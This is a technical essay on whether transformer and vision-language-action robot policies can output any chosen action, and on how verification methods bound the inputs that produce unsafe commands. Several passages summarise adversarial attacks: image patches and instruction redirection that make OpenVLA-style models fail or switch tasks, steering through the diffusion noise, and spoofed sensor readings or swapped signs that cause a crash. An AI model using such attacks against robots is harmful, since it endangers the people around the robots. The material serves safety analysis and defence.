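The policy that Jiang and Haghtalab cite uses small networks in place of E and P, and the argument proves less about these. If the head is built from ordinary layers, there is a number L such that changing its input by one unit changes its output by at most L units. The transformer changes its input by at most C, so removing it and connecting the encoder directly to the head would change the action by at most LC.

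The range of large actions therefore depends only on the encoder and head. If these two, connected directly, can never set a joint's target below −2 radians, the complete policy can never set it below −2 − LC. Both are plain networks without residual connections, and Jiang and Haghtalab's counterexamples show that an output of such a network can have a lower bound. So their theorem doesn't settle whether every action has an input for the one robot policy they name. The answer could be yes or no, depending on the trained weights of the encoder and head.

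### Counting dimensions

Sometimes counting inputs and outputs is enough to rule out surjectivity. If a cart has one distance sensor and two motors, the pair of motor commands traces a curve in the plane of all possible pairs as the sensor reading changes. A curve has no area, so the policy can produce almost none of those pairs.

The same holds for any smooth policy without memory that has fewer observation numbers, m, than action numbers, n:

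1. Cut a unit cube of observations into Nᵐ small cubes with sides of 1/N.
2. A smooth policy changes its output at a limited rate, so it sends each small cube into a region whose width is at most some constant k divided by N. The volume of that region is at most (k/N)ⁿ.
3. All the regions together have a volume of at most Nᵐ × (k/N)ⁿ = kⁿ/Nⁿ⁻ᵐ.
4. Since n is larger than m, this shrinks to zero as N grows, so the image of the cube has zero volume.

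Countably many unit cubes cover the observation space, so the complete image also has zero volume. The limit on the rate of change is essential, because some continuous curves without such a limit fill a square. ReLU networks have sharp corners, but their rate of change is limited, so the result applies to them.

Memory helps only in part. If the cart's policy uses its last two sensor readings, each pair of motor commands can depend on two numbers, so the possible pairs may cover an area. But over a hundred steps the policy receives 100 numbers and outputs 200, so almost all sequences of commands remain unreachable.

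For the successor humanoid policy, the count doesn't rule out producing every action. The action has a target, a stiffness and a damping value for each of Digit's 20 motors, so it has at most 60 numbers, while the observation has 69. The theorem's literal conclusion still fails for this robot, because each step adds only 69 new numbers and the transformer outputs 192, which makes almost all sequences of output vectors impossible. Controlling the robot doesn't require those sequences, since the action head uses the 192 numbers only to compute the much shorter action.

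A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far more than the seven a typical robot arm takes per action. But every pixel value has a minimum and a maximum, so for camera-driven robots the limits on the input matter more than the number of inputs.

### A normalisation after the last block

GPT-2 and Llama, Meta's family of language models, normalise the vector once more after the last block, and so do robot models built on them. The theorem's stack of blocks does not include this step. With it, a linear head has a bounded image even if the observations are unlimited. In the one-dimensional example, the action becomes ½n(x), where x is the block's output, and it stays within ±0.5 for every reading.

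The limit can be loose enough that the bounded image still contains the whole action space. Before any learned scaling, a normalised vector of 192 numbers has a length of √192, or about 13.9. If the row of P for a knee joint has a length of 0.1, the knee's target stays within about 1.39 radians of a fixed value. If the row has a length of 1, the limit would be 13.9 radians, which is more than two full turns and beyond any knee's range.

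The position of the normalisation within each block matters just as much. For the sister model, Radosavovic and colleagues write that LayerNorm comes before each attention layer, which would fit the theorem. But their printed equations add the attention layer's output to the normalised vector, not to the original vector. If the software follows the equations, every block outputs a bounded vector, and no observation can produce an action beyond a certain size. If the equations are a loose way of writing the usual Pre-LayerNorm block, the derivation above applies. Someone with the code could quickly check which is the case.

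### When the observation enters at another position

In the humanoid models, the action head takes its input from the output at the position where the newest observation entered. Residual connections carry the observation directly to that output, which is why the action can grow with the observation.

Vision-language-action models instead place the pieces of the camera image and the words of the instruction in a sequence and produce the action at later positions. *Beyond Data Scaling*, a 2026 comparison of such models, describes one common design, OFT, which appends a fixed set of "action query tokens" to the sequence and computes the action from the outputs at those positions.

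At a query position, the input vector is a learned constant q. By Jiang and Haghtalab's bound, the output vector lies within C of q, whatever the camera shows. This is because the image can affect the output only through the attention layers, which average normalised vectors. Any continuous head that reads this output therefore has a bounded range, even if an attacker could make the pixel values arbitrarily large. Jiang and Haghtalab do not draw this conclusion in their paper.

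As a toy example, let q = 1 and let the attention layer add 4n(o) from the camera's position. The output, 1 + 4n(o), always lies between −3 and 5, so no observation gives 10. The humanoid-style block, o − 4n(o), does give 10, at o = 13.99.

The mechanism that makes every output reachable in the theorem is therefore absent from these robots, for the same reason that it is absent from a chatbot's second step. This gives less protection than it may seem to, because C is likely to be large. The vectors in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 have 4,096 numbers, so a normalised vector has a length of 64 before learned scaling, and each of the 32 blocks can add a multiple of that. The motors also accept only a limited range of commands, and the bound does not prevent the network from producing every command in that range.

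### Five kinds of action head

The last learned component decides what form the image can take. The table assumes a transformer of the kind described above.

| Action head | How it produces a command | Commands it can output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Multiplies the final vector by a matrix | A bounded set if the observation is limited or enters at another position, or if a final normalisation intervenes. Otherwise all if PE has full row rank, and if not, only those within a limited distance of a flat set such as a line |
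| Tanh-squashed | Passes a linear output through tanh and scales it to the motor's limits | All strictly between the limits if the linear output covers every value; fewer if it is bounded |
| Gaussian | Outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the robot may draw at random | All when drawing at random; when using the centre, only what the network computing the centre can output |
| Discretised tokens | Scores a finite list of values for each dimension and picks the best | A finite grid, less any value that can never score highest |
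| Diffusion or flow | Turns random noise into an action in small steps | All, for almost all weights, if the noise is free; a bounded set if the noise is fixed |

A network with a tanh head may be unable to produce commands near the ends of the range. If the linear output never exceeds 2, the command never exceeds tanh 2, or about 96% of the motor's limit. For the cart, the unreachable commands would include the hardest braking.

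A Gaussian head has full support only while the robot samples its actions at random. Radosavovic and colleagues train their successor humanoid policy by sampling actions from a Gaussian so that it explores, but at test time the robot uses the mean.

#### Bins

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source vision-language-action model, built on Llama 2, that predicts actions as strings of tokens, just as a language model predicts text. The model divides each dimension of the action into 256 bins and overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with tokens for those bins. With seven dimensions, there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible actions, which form a very fine grid with zero volume in the continuous action space.

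The bins cover only the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training actions. Suppose those percentiles were −2 and 2 centimetres per step for sideways movement. The bins would then be about 0.16 millimetres wide, and no image or instruction could make the model command a sideways movement of 5 centimetres per step. This limit holds for every input and needs no proof about the weights. Like a final tanh, though, it is the same in every state. It also reflects what demonstrators usually did, so it may exclude a rare, fast movement that the robot needs to avoid someone.

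According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), OpenVLA receives one image at each step and no history. It therefore predicts all seven tokens of an action from the same image, using each token to predict the next. An attacker can choose a new image for each action but not for each token, whereas the policy in the theorem about robot policies receives a new observation before every output.

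#### Flow matching

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and updates its output in the same way. *ActionCache* (2026) describes how a flow head turns noise into a "chunk", a list of several consecutive actions. Each step replaces the half-finished chunk a with a + h v(a), where h is the step size and v is again the trained network.

Jiang and Haghtalab's result for diffusion requires v to receive a only through a normalisation. A robot's action head may break this condition. If a matrix E encodes the noisy chunk and a matrix P decodes the result, the residual connections carry a straight through, and v(a) equals PEa plus a bounded term. The step becomes

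new a = (I + hPE)a + a bounded term,

where I is the matrix that leaves a unchanged. By the fixed-point argument, the step still reaches every output as long as I + hPE doesn't flatten any direction, and only exceptional weights make it do so.

If the head normalises its last vector before decoding, v is bounded, so the step is surjective for all weights. This normalisation therefore guarantees that a flow head can produce any action, given the right noise, whereas it bounds the actions of a head that computes them directly.

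An attacker who controls only the camera has much less influence over a flow head's output. The model *A1* (2026), for example, passes the image and instruction to its flow head through attention, so for any given noise, these inputs can shift the chunk only by a limited amount. If v never exceeds 5 in length, the whole run moves the chunk by at most 5, because the step sizes add up to 1. But developers usually scale actions so that most training values lie between about −1 and 1, and on that scale a shift of 5 could cover the entire range.

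The theorem about sequences also applies less directly when a policy outputs actions in chunks. The proof works by choosing one observation for each action, but a robot that carries out a chunk of 20 actions before computing the next chunk uses a single observation for all 20.

### What recent robot models use

None of these heads has replaced all the others. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) traces bins from Google's early models RT-1 and RT-2 to OpenVLA, and describes direct regression in OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs continuous numbers. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) places bins in the early models and diffusion or flow in the more recent ones. *ActionCache* calls models with flow heads a prominent class. *Beyond Data Scaling* finds flow heads in the PI and GR00T families, and *VLA-JEPA* (2026) also uses one.

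Developers have practical reasons to replace regression heads with diffusion or flow heads. Regression heads tend to learn the average of the actions in the data, and *X-DiffVLA* (2026) points out that the robot may be physically unable to perform the average action. If half the demonstrations pass a post on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the post. A diffusion or flow head can represent both routes. Flow heads need fewer steps than diffusion heads to generate an action, so the robot can update its actions more often.

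Discrete tokens remain in use because they train well. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) reports that they slow the robot down when it runs, but that training on them preserves more of what the underlying vision-language model learned. Newer tokens are also more compact than OpenVLA's bins. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes FAST+, which applies a cosine transform to the actions, much as JPEG does to images, and then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. Some developers offer more than one design. *A1*, for example, has one version with a flow head and another with a regression head.

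Two robots can use almost the same vision-language model and still have policies with different kinds of image, meaning the set of actions a policy can output. The image is a finite set if the policy chooses actions from bins, and a bounded region if it regresses them from query tokens. With a flow head, the image depends on whether the noise counts as an input. The claim that "transformer policies are surjective" is therefore too general to cover all three designs.

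### Actions that can never win

A policy with a discrete head may be unable to choose some of the actions on its list. The head has a weight vector for each action and scores the action by taking the dot product of that vector and the network's final vector. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose that a small wheeled robot has five actions and a final vector of two numbers, (h₁, h₂). Its weight vectors, with no bias, are:

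| Action | Weight vector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | (1, 0) | h₁ |
| Left | (−1, 0) | −h₁ |
| Forward | (0, 1) | h₂ |
| Back | (0, −1) | −h₂ |
| Stop | (0, 0) | 0 |

The highest of the first four scores is the larger of |h₁| and |h₂|, which is never below zero. Stop can at most tie with the other four, and only when h₁ and h₂ are both zero. So no observation gives stop a strictly higher score than the other four, even if the rest of the network is surjective.

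Suppose the weight vectors are plotted as points with a rubber band stretched around them. Without a bias, an action can be the strict winner for some final vector only if its point is a corner of the shape the band makes. Here the four movements are the corners of a square and stop is in the middle, so stop can't be the strict winner without a bias.

If the robot draws its action at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the scores, stop does occur. Its probability is

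1 / (1 + eʰ¹ + e⁻ʰ¹ + eʰ² + e⁻ʰ²),

writing h1 and h2 in the exponents for the two numbers. This is at most 1/5, again when both are zero. The random policy has full support, yet no input can make it stop reliably.

Adding a constant, called a bias, to each action's score in the head can fix this fault. If we subtract ½ from the scores of the four movements, stop has the highest score whenever |h₁| and |h₂| are both below ½. More generally, if we subtract half the squared length of each action's weight vector from its score, the action with the highest score is the one whose weight vector is closest to the final vector. Every action whose weight vector differs from all the others can then be chosen.

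Large models are less likely to have this fault because their final vectors are so long. OpenVLA has 256 action tokens and a final vector of 4,096 numbers. Unless the tokens' weight vectors happen to be linearly dependent, for each action token there is a final vector that gives it a score of 1 and the other 255 a score of 0. Other words in the vocabulary could still score higher, unless the software ignores them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that outputs that can never score highest are possible but rare.

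These arguments assume that the final vector can take any value. In OpenVLA it can't, because the image reaches the positions that predict the action only through attention. A token that would score highest for some final vector may therefore not score highest for any image. An unreachable action may also be a safe one. The small robot can't produce its safest action, and its developers might not notice if they tested only for harmful behaviour.

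### Measuring a given robot

For a network with a linear encoder and head, an engineer could first calculate two bounds from the weights. If σB − ‖P‖C is larger than the norm of every command the interface accepts, the network can produce all of those commands from inputs within the sensors' limits. If some command has a norm larger than ‖PE‖B + ‖P‖C, no input within those limits produces it. Estimates of C that add up the worst case of every block are likely to be very loose, so for many networks neither bound will show whether every command can be produced.

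An engineer could test any of the heads directly by treating the whole chain as one function, from the sensor readings to the command that the motors receive after any clipping. The engineer would choose a target command and use gradient descent to find an input within the sensors' limits that brings the output as close to the target as possible. Jiang and Haghtalab's search on GPT-2 was similar, but it let the input take any value. Bins have no slope to follow, so the search would have to use the scores instead. A flow head would need two searches, one with the noise fixed and one that can vary the noise as well as the input.

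Testing every command is possible only for the simplest robots. Ten values for each of the humanoid policy's 32 action numbers would make 10³² combinations. A practical list of commands to test would include those that could do harm, such as extreme joint targets or a negative stiffness, and those that must remain available, such as a full stop.

A failed search doesn't show that a command is unreachable. To show that, the engineer would need bounds on the network's output of the kind that verification tools compute. The humanoid policy would be a good first network to try because it has only 1.4 million weights, fewer than a fiftieth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

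## Can the inputs that produce an unsafe action arise or be found?

If an engineer finds an observation that makes a robot send a dangerous command, how much it matters depends on how the robot could receive it. Working sensors may produce the observation in ordinary operation, when the robot has reached the state it describes. A faulty sensor may produce it when the robot is in a different state. Or an adversary may choose it, either directly or by changing the robot's surroundings.

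The closed-loop proof for the cart assumes an accurate sensor, so it covers only ordinary operation. Suppose the cart is 0.5 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s. It needs v²/6 = 0.375 metres to stop, so it can stop in time. With a correct reading, the policy commands 3 tanh(−2.5), about −2.96 m/s², and the cart never touches the wall. But if the distance sensor misses its echo and reports its maximum range of 10 metres, d − 2v becomes 7 and the command is almost exactly +3 m/s².

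If the controller updates every tenth of a second, one such reading is enough to cause a crash. By the next update, the cart is 0.335 metres from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s, and it needs 0.54 metres to stop. The barrier filter would let the command through if it used the same reading.

The reading d = 10, v = 1.5 is an ordinary observation, and accelerating is a reasonable response to it. The reading is dangerous only because it arrives when the cart lacks the room to accelerate safely. An attacker who wants this cart to accelerate therefore only needs to make it behave as if it had room, and doesn't need a strange input or a theorem that one exists.

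### Computing the preimage

The cart's policy is simple enough that we can find the preimage of a given kind of command, which is the set of all observations that produce it. The policy commands acceleration whenever d > 2v, and it commands more than 2.9 m/s² whenever d > 2v + 2.04.

A verification program that checks whether the policy can ever accelerate would return "yes" and perhaps one example, such as a cart at rest 10 metres away. The preimage also shows how large a sensor error would make the policy accelerate when it shouldn't. At 1.5 m/s, the policy accelerates only if the distance reading exceeds 3 metres. If the cart is really 0.5 metres away, the sensor has to overstate the distance by more than 2.5 metres. An engineer can compare that figure with the sensor's known errors.

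For larger networks the preimage has no such formula. A ReLU network divides its input space into many pieces and is linear on each one, so an exact method can compute the preimage on each piece and combine the results. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so most methods approximate the preimage instead.

The small network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with inputs from −1 to 1, shows how approximation works. Linear relaxation gave the bounds

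(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 1.

Suppose outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe. The lower bound is at least 0.5 when x ≥ 0, so every input from 0 to 1 is unsafe, and this interval is an under-approximation of the preimage. The upper bound is at least 0.5 only when x ≥ −0.5, so no input below −0.5 is unsafe, and the interval from −0.5 to 1 is an over-approximation. In this example, the over-approximation is the exact preimage, and the under-approximation covers two-thirds of it.

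If all of the robot's real observations lie outside an over-approximation of the unsafe preimage, the unsafe action can't occur. An under-approximation can't be used to prove this, but every input in it does produce the unsafe action.

Probabilistic methods are faster, but their results are not certain. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) propose one called RF-ProVe in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains a set of decision trees to separate the inputs that give the chosen output from those that don't. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. The method keeps the boxes that seem to contain only inputs with the chosen output, then tests each box with fresh samples.

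If less than 99.5% of a box gives the chosen output, the probability that n random samples from it all give that output is below 0.995ⁿ. With 1,379 samples this is under 0.1%, so a box that passes is very likely to be at least 99.5% correct. The 0.1% applies to each box separately, so the chance of accepting at least one bad box grows with the number of boxes tested.

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with three other methods, including PREMAP, a 2025 method whose boxes contain no wrong inputs. The table gives results for two of their four tasks. In one, networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In the other, Dubins Rejoin, a simulated aircraft has to join a second one in formation.

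| Task and method | Boxes or other regions | Preimage covered | Wrongly included | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance, exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance, PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance, RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Rejoin, PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Rejoin, ε-ProVe (an earlier probabilistic method) | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
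| Rejoin, RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Fewer boxes make the result easier to read and use. Marzari and colleagues suggest that engineers could retrain the network on examples from the unsafe regions, or have the robot avoid those regions when it runs.

For safety, the missing tenth matters more than the speed. These results are under-approximations, so an unsafe input may lie in the part they leave out. Random sampling is also poor at finding small unsafe regions, which an adversary may be looking for. If the inputs that produce a dangerous command fill one millionth of the input space, 20,000 random samples have a 98% chance of missing all of them.

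A preimage can also consist of separate parts. The block x − 4n(x) from the discussion of the theorem outputs values between −0.1 and 0.1 for inputs in three separate intervals, around −3.87, 0 and 3.87. An engineer who found one of these intervals might not look for the other two.

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, avoid the search by designing a predictor whose preimages are easy to write down. It computes several functions, each of which increases with distance from its own centre, and outputs the smallest. In one dimension, take

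F(x) = the smaller of |x − 1| and 0.5 + (x + 2)².

F(x) is at most 1 exactly when at least one of the two terms is at most 1. The first term gives the interval from 0 to 2 and the second gives roughly −2.71 to −1.29, so the preimage is the union of these intervals. With more inputs, the intervals become ellipsoids. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such predictors can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. The predictor outputs a single number, so it would suit an estimate of risk or clearance better than a humanoid's 32 joint commands. The preimage is exact for the learned predictor, but the predictions may be wrong.

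### Which observations a running robot meets

Most of a preimage may consist of inputs that no sensor would deliver. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, looked for images that networks trained on handwritten digits would assign to a chosen digit. For every digit, they found images that the networks assigned to it with a probability of at least 0.9. For all but the simplest network, these images looked like random noise. One of the networks classified real digits with 99.8% accuracy, so high accuracy on real images is little evidence of how a network treats other inputs. But a camera pointed at a sheet of paper wouldn't produce the images they found by itself.

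A robot's ordinary observations come from the states it passes through. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove that the states a trained policy reaches from a given starting state over a short time lie close to a smooth surface. If an action consists of n numbers, the surface has at most 2n + 1 dimensions, however many numbers describe the state.

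The count comes from expanding the robot's motion over a short time. The actions push the state directly in n directions, and the way those pushes change as the state moves adds at most n more. The motion without any action adds one. The theorem's statement gives 2n + 1 and its proof sketch gives 2n + 2 when the time can vary, but both are on the order of n.

The proof requires strict conditions. The physics must be smooth and deterministic, and the action must enter the equations of motion linearly. The policy is a two-layer network in the limit of infinite width, trained in very small steps, and the proof replaces it with an approximation that is linear in its weights. Even then, the states are only concentrated near the surface, with an error that grows as the cube of the elapsed time.

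Tiwari and colleagues tested the prediction on four simulated robots: Walker2D, Cheetah, Reacher and Swimmer. They trained policies with one wide hidden layer, recorded the states the policies reached and estimated the dimension of that set of states. For all four robots, the estimate was below the limit of 2n + 1 and far below the number of state variables. Cheetah has six motorised joints, so its limit is 2 × 6 + 1 = 13.

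They also tested a system with one control input and between 3 and 10 state variables, designed so that some sequence of controls could take it to any state. The states reached by 1,000 randomly chosen policies still had an estimated dimension of no more than 3. A robot may therefore be physically able to reach every state while its policies visit only a low-dimensional subset.

If the surface has fewer dimensions than the observation, an input chosen freely from all possible lists of numbers will almost certainly lie off it. The humanoid Digit has 20 motors, which would limit the surface to 41 dimensions, while its observation has 69 numbers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Digit, because its policy is a transformer and its feet strike the ground abruptly.

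Even where the theorem holds, it limits the surface's dimension but not its location. When the cart starts from rest at 10 metres, its states form a single curve, but the policy commands almost full acceleration at the start of that curve. To rule out an unsafe action, one has to show that the surface does not intersect that action's preimage.

Comparing successive readings rules out more inputs. If the cart's sensor reports 0.65 metres and a tenth of a second later reports 10 metres, the cart would have to be moving away from the wall at more than 90 m/s. A simple program could reject the second reading as impossible, although each reading is ordinary by itself. Slow errors are harder to catch, because an error that grows by 5 centimetres per reading might pass the same check and would reach 2.5 metres in five seconds.

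### Proofs that start from the camera

When a controller uses a camera, we need to know which pictures each physical state can produce. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues model this for the taxiing aircraft with a generative network that earlier researchers had trained to imitate the camera. The network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, and outputs a small picture of the runway. Connecting it to the controller's network gives a single network with four inputs, which ordinary verification methods can handle.

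They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could move to from each. They then worked backwards from the edge of the runway to find which cells are safe. They could verify 90% of the cells when the controller updated its steering once a second, 76% at ten updates a second, and none at 100. The percentage fell because each update makes the calculation slightly less precise, even though frequent updates normally improve control.

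Their own method treats the steering as continuous and approximates the network with a separate linear formula in each cell, plus a margin for error. It verified 84% of the cells. The guarantee holds only if the margins are large enough to cover the approximation error, and the verification tools could neither confirm nor refute this for around 80% of the cells. Some queries ran for 12 hours without an answer. In a few of the remaining cells, the tools found the original margin about 5% too small, so the researchers widened the margins, and the method then verified 83% of the cells.

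The proof covers every picture that the generative network can produce from its four inputs, but it also leaves out real pictures with features the network never learned to generate, such as a shadow, a puddle or a painted mark.

A geometric model would replace the generative network with the rules of perspective. Suppose the cart estimates its distance from the width of a one-metre sign on the wall, which appears 100/d pixels wide from d metres away. The sign is 10 pixels wide at 10 metres and 200 at half a metre, and a proof could cover every width in between. But a 5-centimetre sign is also 10 pixels wide at half a metre. If someone swaps the signs, the cart gets a reading of 10 metres when it is half a metre from the wall, even though the camera and the formula work correctly. The proof does not apply here because it holds only for a one-metre sign.

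### Manipulated images and instructions

Several groups have tested how vision-language-action models respond to an adversary. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that manipulated what the camera captured on a robot controlled by OpenVLA. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different team) tests an attacker with less information. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) tests slight changes to the written instruction, with the camera input unaltered.

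| Work | Access assumed | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | The model's internals | Simulation | Up to 100% of tasks failed, against 23.5% normally and 28.3% with random noise in the image |
| The same | The same | Real robot arm, 100 trials | The attack succeeded in over 43% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Information from inside the model, but only the first 40 frames of an episode | Simulation | 72% to 90% success, depending on the group of tasks |
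| The same, with 10 frames | The same, with 10 frames | Simulation | 33% to 83% success |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Trial runs of the same model in the same surroundings | Simulation and real robots | Over 90% success in producing a chosen outcome for seven of nine model designs |

The failure rates in the two image studies aren't directly comparable. In the 2024 study, OpenVLA failed 46% of the time on the group of long tasks with no attack. In the 2026 study, one of the older attacks scored only 12% on the same group when it had 10 frames, so the two papers probably count failures differently or use different versions of the model.

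In the 2024 study, manipulated images prepared with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data also made other versions fail in simulation, in some cases every time. An attacker might therefore be able to use a related public model instead of the one in the robot. The drop from 100% in simulation to 43% on the real arm suggests that physical conditions weaken the attack considerably, though the tasks also differed.

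These failure rates don't show that an attacker can make the policy produce any action they choose. A robot that stands still or waves its arm at random fails every task. Most sequences of actions fail, so making a robot fail is much easier than making it carry out one particular sequence.

The 2024 study did include attacks aimed at a chosen action. They tried to set selected parts of the command to zero, so that the arm would stop moving or turning in those directions. When the attacks targeted movement in all three directions, every simulated task failed. But the study mainly reports failure rates, so it's hard to tell how often the model output the chosen value. The commands did come closer to the target as the manipulated area grew. Failure rates can also understate the attacker's control. Attacks on one of the arm's three rotations caused only 68% of tasks to fail, and the researchers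 suggest that many of the tasks don't need that rotation.

Earlier work by Jones and colleagues, summarised by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, gives better evidence about chosen actions. Altered instructions made OpenVLA output chosen low-level commands and keep outputting them over many steps as the camera image changed. This is close to what Jiang and Haghtalab predict, but their theorem doesn't cover OpenVLA's design, so the attack must work for some other reason. A network can be easy to manipulate without being surjective.

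Repeating one command still isn't the same as controlling what the robot accomplishes. Putting a bowl on a plate takes a series of different movements, and each changes what the camera sees next. An input that works on recorded images may fail once the robot has moved somewhere the recording never went. Puthumanaillam and colleagues express this as a bound. Let εₖ be the difference, at step k, between the robot's action and the action that a controller pursuing the attacker's goal would take in the same state. After K steps, the robot's distance from that controller's final state is at most

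L × (αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁), with the last term being the error at step K − 1.

Here L measures how strongly an action affects the next state, and α measures how fast differences between states grow. If α is 1.1 and the episode has 20 steps, the first error counts about six times as much as the last. The attacker has to keep the errors small in the states that the attack itself produces.

In the main example, the instruction still appeared to ask the robot to put the bowl on the stove, but the robot put it on the plate. An attack counted as a success only if the robot reached the attacker's goal and did not complete the original task. An earlier check confirmed that the model could reach that goal when asked for it plainly. So the results show that an attacker can switch a robot from one task it has learned to another, but not that an attacker can produce movements the robot never learned,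 which the surjectivity theorem would allow.

### Noise as an input

The random noise that a diffusion policy starts from is also an input, so whoever chooses it has some control over the action.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this control to improve robots. They leave the diffusion policy unchanged and train a small second policy to choose the noise. On real robots, the success rate in some cases rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes. The method only has to supply the noise and see the resulting action, so it needs no access to the diffusion policy's weights. A company might allow customers to do this over the internet.

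A single choice of noise can be enough to produce behaviour that the training data doesn't contain. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, replaced the random noise with one fixed list of numbers, used at every step. By searching for a good list, they improved performance on 46 of 51 tasks. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pass three rows of obstacles. They tried 300 fixed lists, and a few led the arm along a route that none of the demonstrations had taken.

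It is less clear whether the method can produce every action. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that diffusion models, unlike some invertible networks, don't guarantee this. Jiang and Haghtalab's corollary does guarantee it for deterministic diffusion models that normalise their input at each step, if the noise can be arbitrarily large. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), which applies the method to robots that move among people, notes that different noise can give nearly the same action. Patil and colleagues found that similar noise can also give very different actions, so the noise inputs that produce a given action may be scattered and hard to map.

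In ordinary operation the policy draws its own noise, and the size of that noise hardly varies. A chunk of 16 steps with 7 numbers each has 112 numbers. If each comes from a standard normal distribution, its square averages 1, so the squared norm of the noise averages 112 and the norm is usually close to √112, or about 10.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The probability of a norm above 15 is less than 3 in 100 million, and the probability of a norm above 20 is less than 1 in 10³¹. An action that needs noise this large, or noise with a norm below 5, practically never occurs by chance.

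Noise with a typical norm can still produce some dangerous actions. An engineer could estimate how often this happens by running the policy many times from the same observation.

These probabilities don't apply to an attacker who can set the noise. The simplest protection is to generate the noise inside the controller and accept none from outside. If customers need to steer the policy, the controller could refuse any noise with a norm above 14. That would reject fewer than one in 40,000 random draws but exclude the extreme noise that the corollary may depend on.

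### What would settle the question

The dispute is about how often an attacker can make a robot issue a command chosen in advance, using only inputs the robot could really receive. A direct test would start with a list of dangerous pairs of state and command, such as full acceleration half a metre from a wall, and search for inputs that produce each command under increasingly strict limits. The search could first use any readings within the sensors' range, then only sequences of readings that fit the robot's motion, and finally only readings produced by changing objects in front of a real robot. At each stage, the testers would report how close the robot's command came to the chosen one and whether the task failed.

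If the search still succeeded at the last stage, Jiang and Haghtalab's warning would hold in practice for that robot. If it failed once the readings had to be consistent with the robot's motion, checking the readings for that consistency would be a better defence than more training. A failed search would not prove that no dangerous inputs exist. Proving that would require computing, for each dangerous command, a set that contains every input producing it (an over-approximation of its preimage), and showing that the set contains none of the observations possible in the corresponding state.

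For a robot with a camera, that proof would also need evidence that its model of the images is complete enough. Researchers could photograph the taxiway in weather and light missing from the generative network's training data, and measure how many of the new pictures the network can closely reproduce. The proof would not cover the pictures that the network can't reproduce.

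## How much can be proved about what a controller will not do?

The simplest safety guarantee would be that a network never outputs a certain dangerous action, whatever its input. If the network is surjective, that statement is false, so any provable guarantee must restrict the inputs or rely on a component after the network, such as a safety filter.

The block x − 4n(x) from the discussion of the theorem, for example, can output every number, including 10, if its input is unrestricted. If the sensor reports only values from −5 to 5, the outputs stay between about −1.88 and 1.88, so a tool could prove that the block never outputs 10 for those inputs. Clipping the output to between −2 and 2 would exclude 10 for every input, without any proof about the block.

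A network whose architecture is only almost always surjective may miss a set of outputs with zero volume. For example, it might never output exactly 10, but for almost all weights it still outputs something between 9.99 and 10.01, so a guarantee that excludes only that exact value is useless for safety.

### Deciding whether a small network covers every number

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output, Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the network is surjective is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Every known algorithm for them can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast one exists.

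The question is simpler if the neurons have no biases. The network then adds and subtracts terms of the form ReLU(w·x), where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, so multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If some input gives the output 2, scaling that input can give any positive output. Scaling an input with a negative output can likewise give any negative output, and the zero input gives 0. The network is therefore surjective exactly when some input gives a positive output and another gives a negative one.

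Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Since f(1, −1) = 1, f produces every positive number. ReLU(z) is always at least z and at least zero, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁ + x₂ and at least zero. The network subtracts only ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is the larger of those two numbers, so f is never negative and therefore not surjective.

A small change to one weight reverses the answer. If the last term is ReLU(x₁ + 1.1x₂), the input (0, 1) gives 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, while (1, −1) still gives 1. The new network is surjective and outputs −10 at (0, 100).

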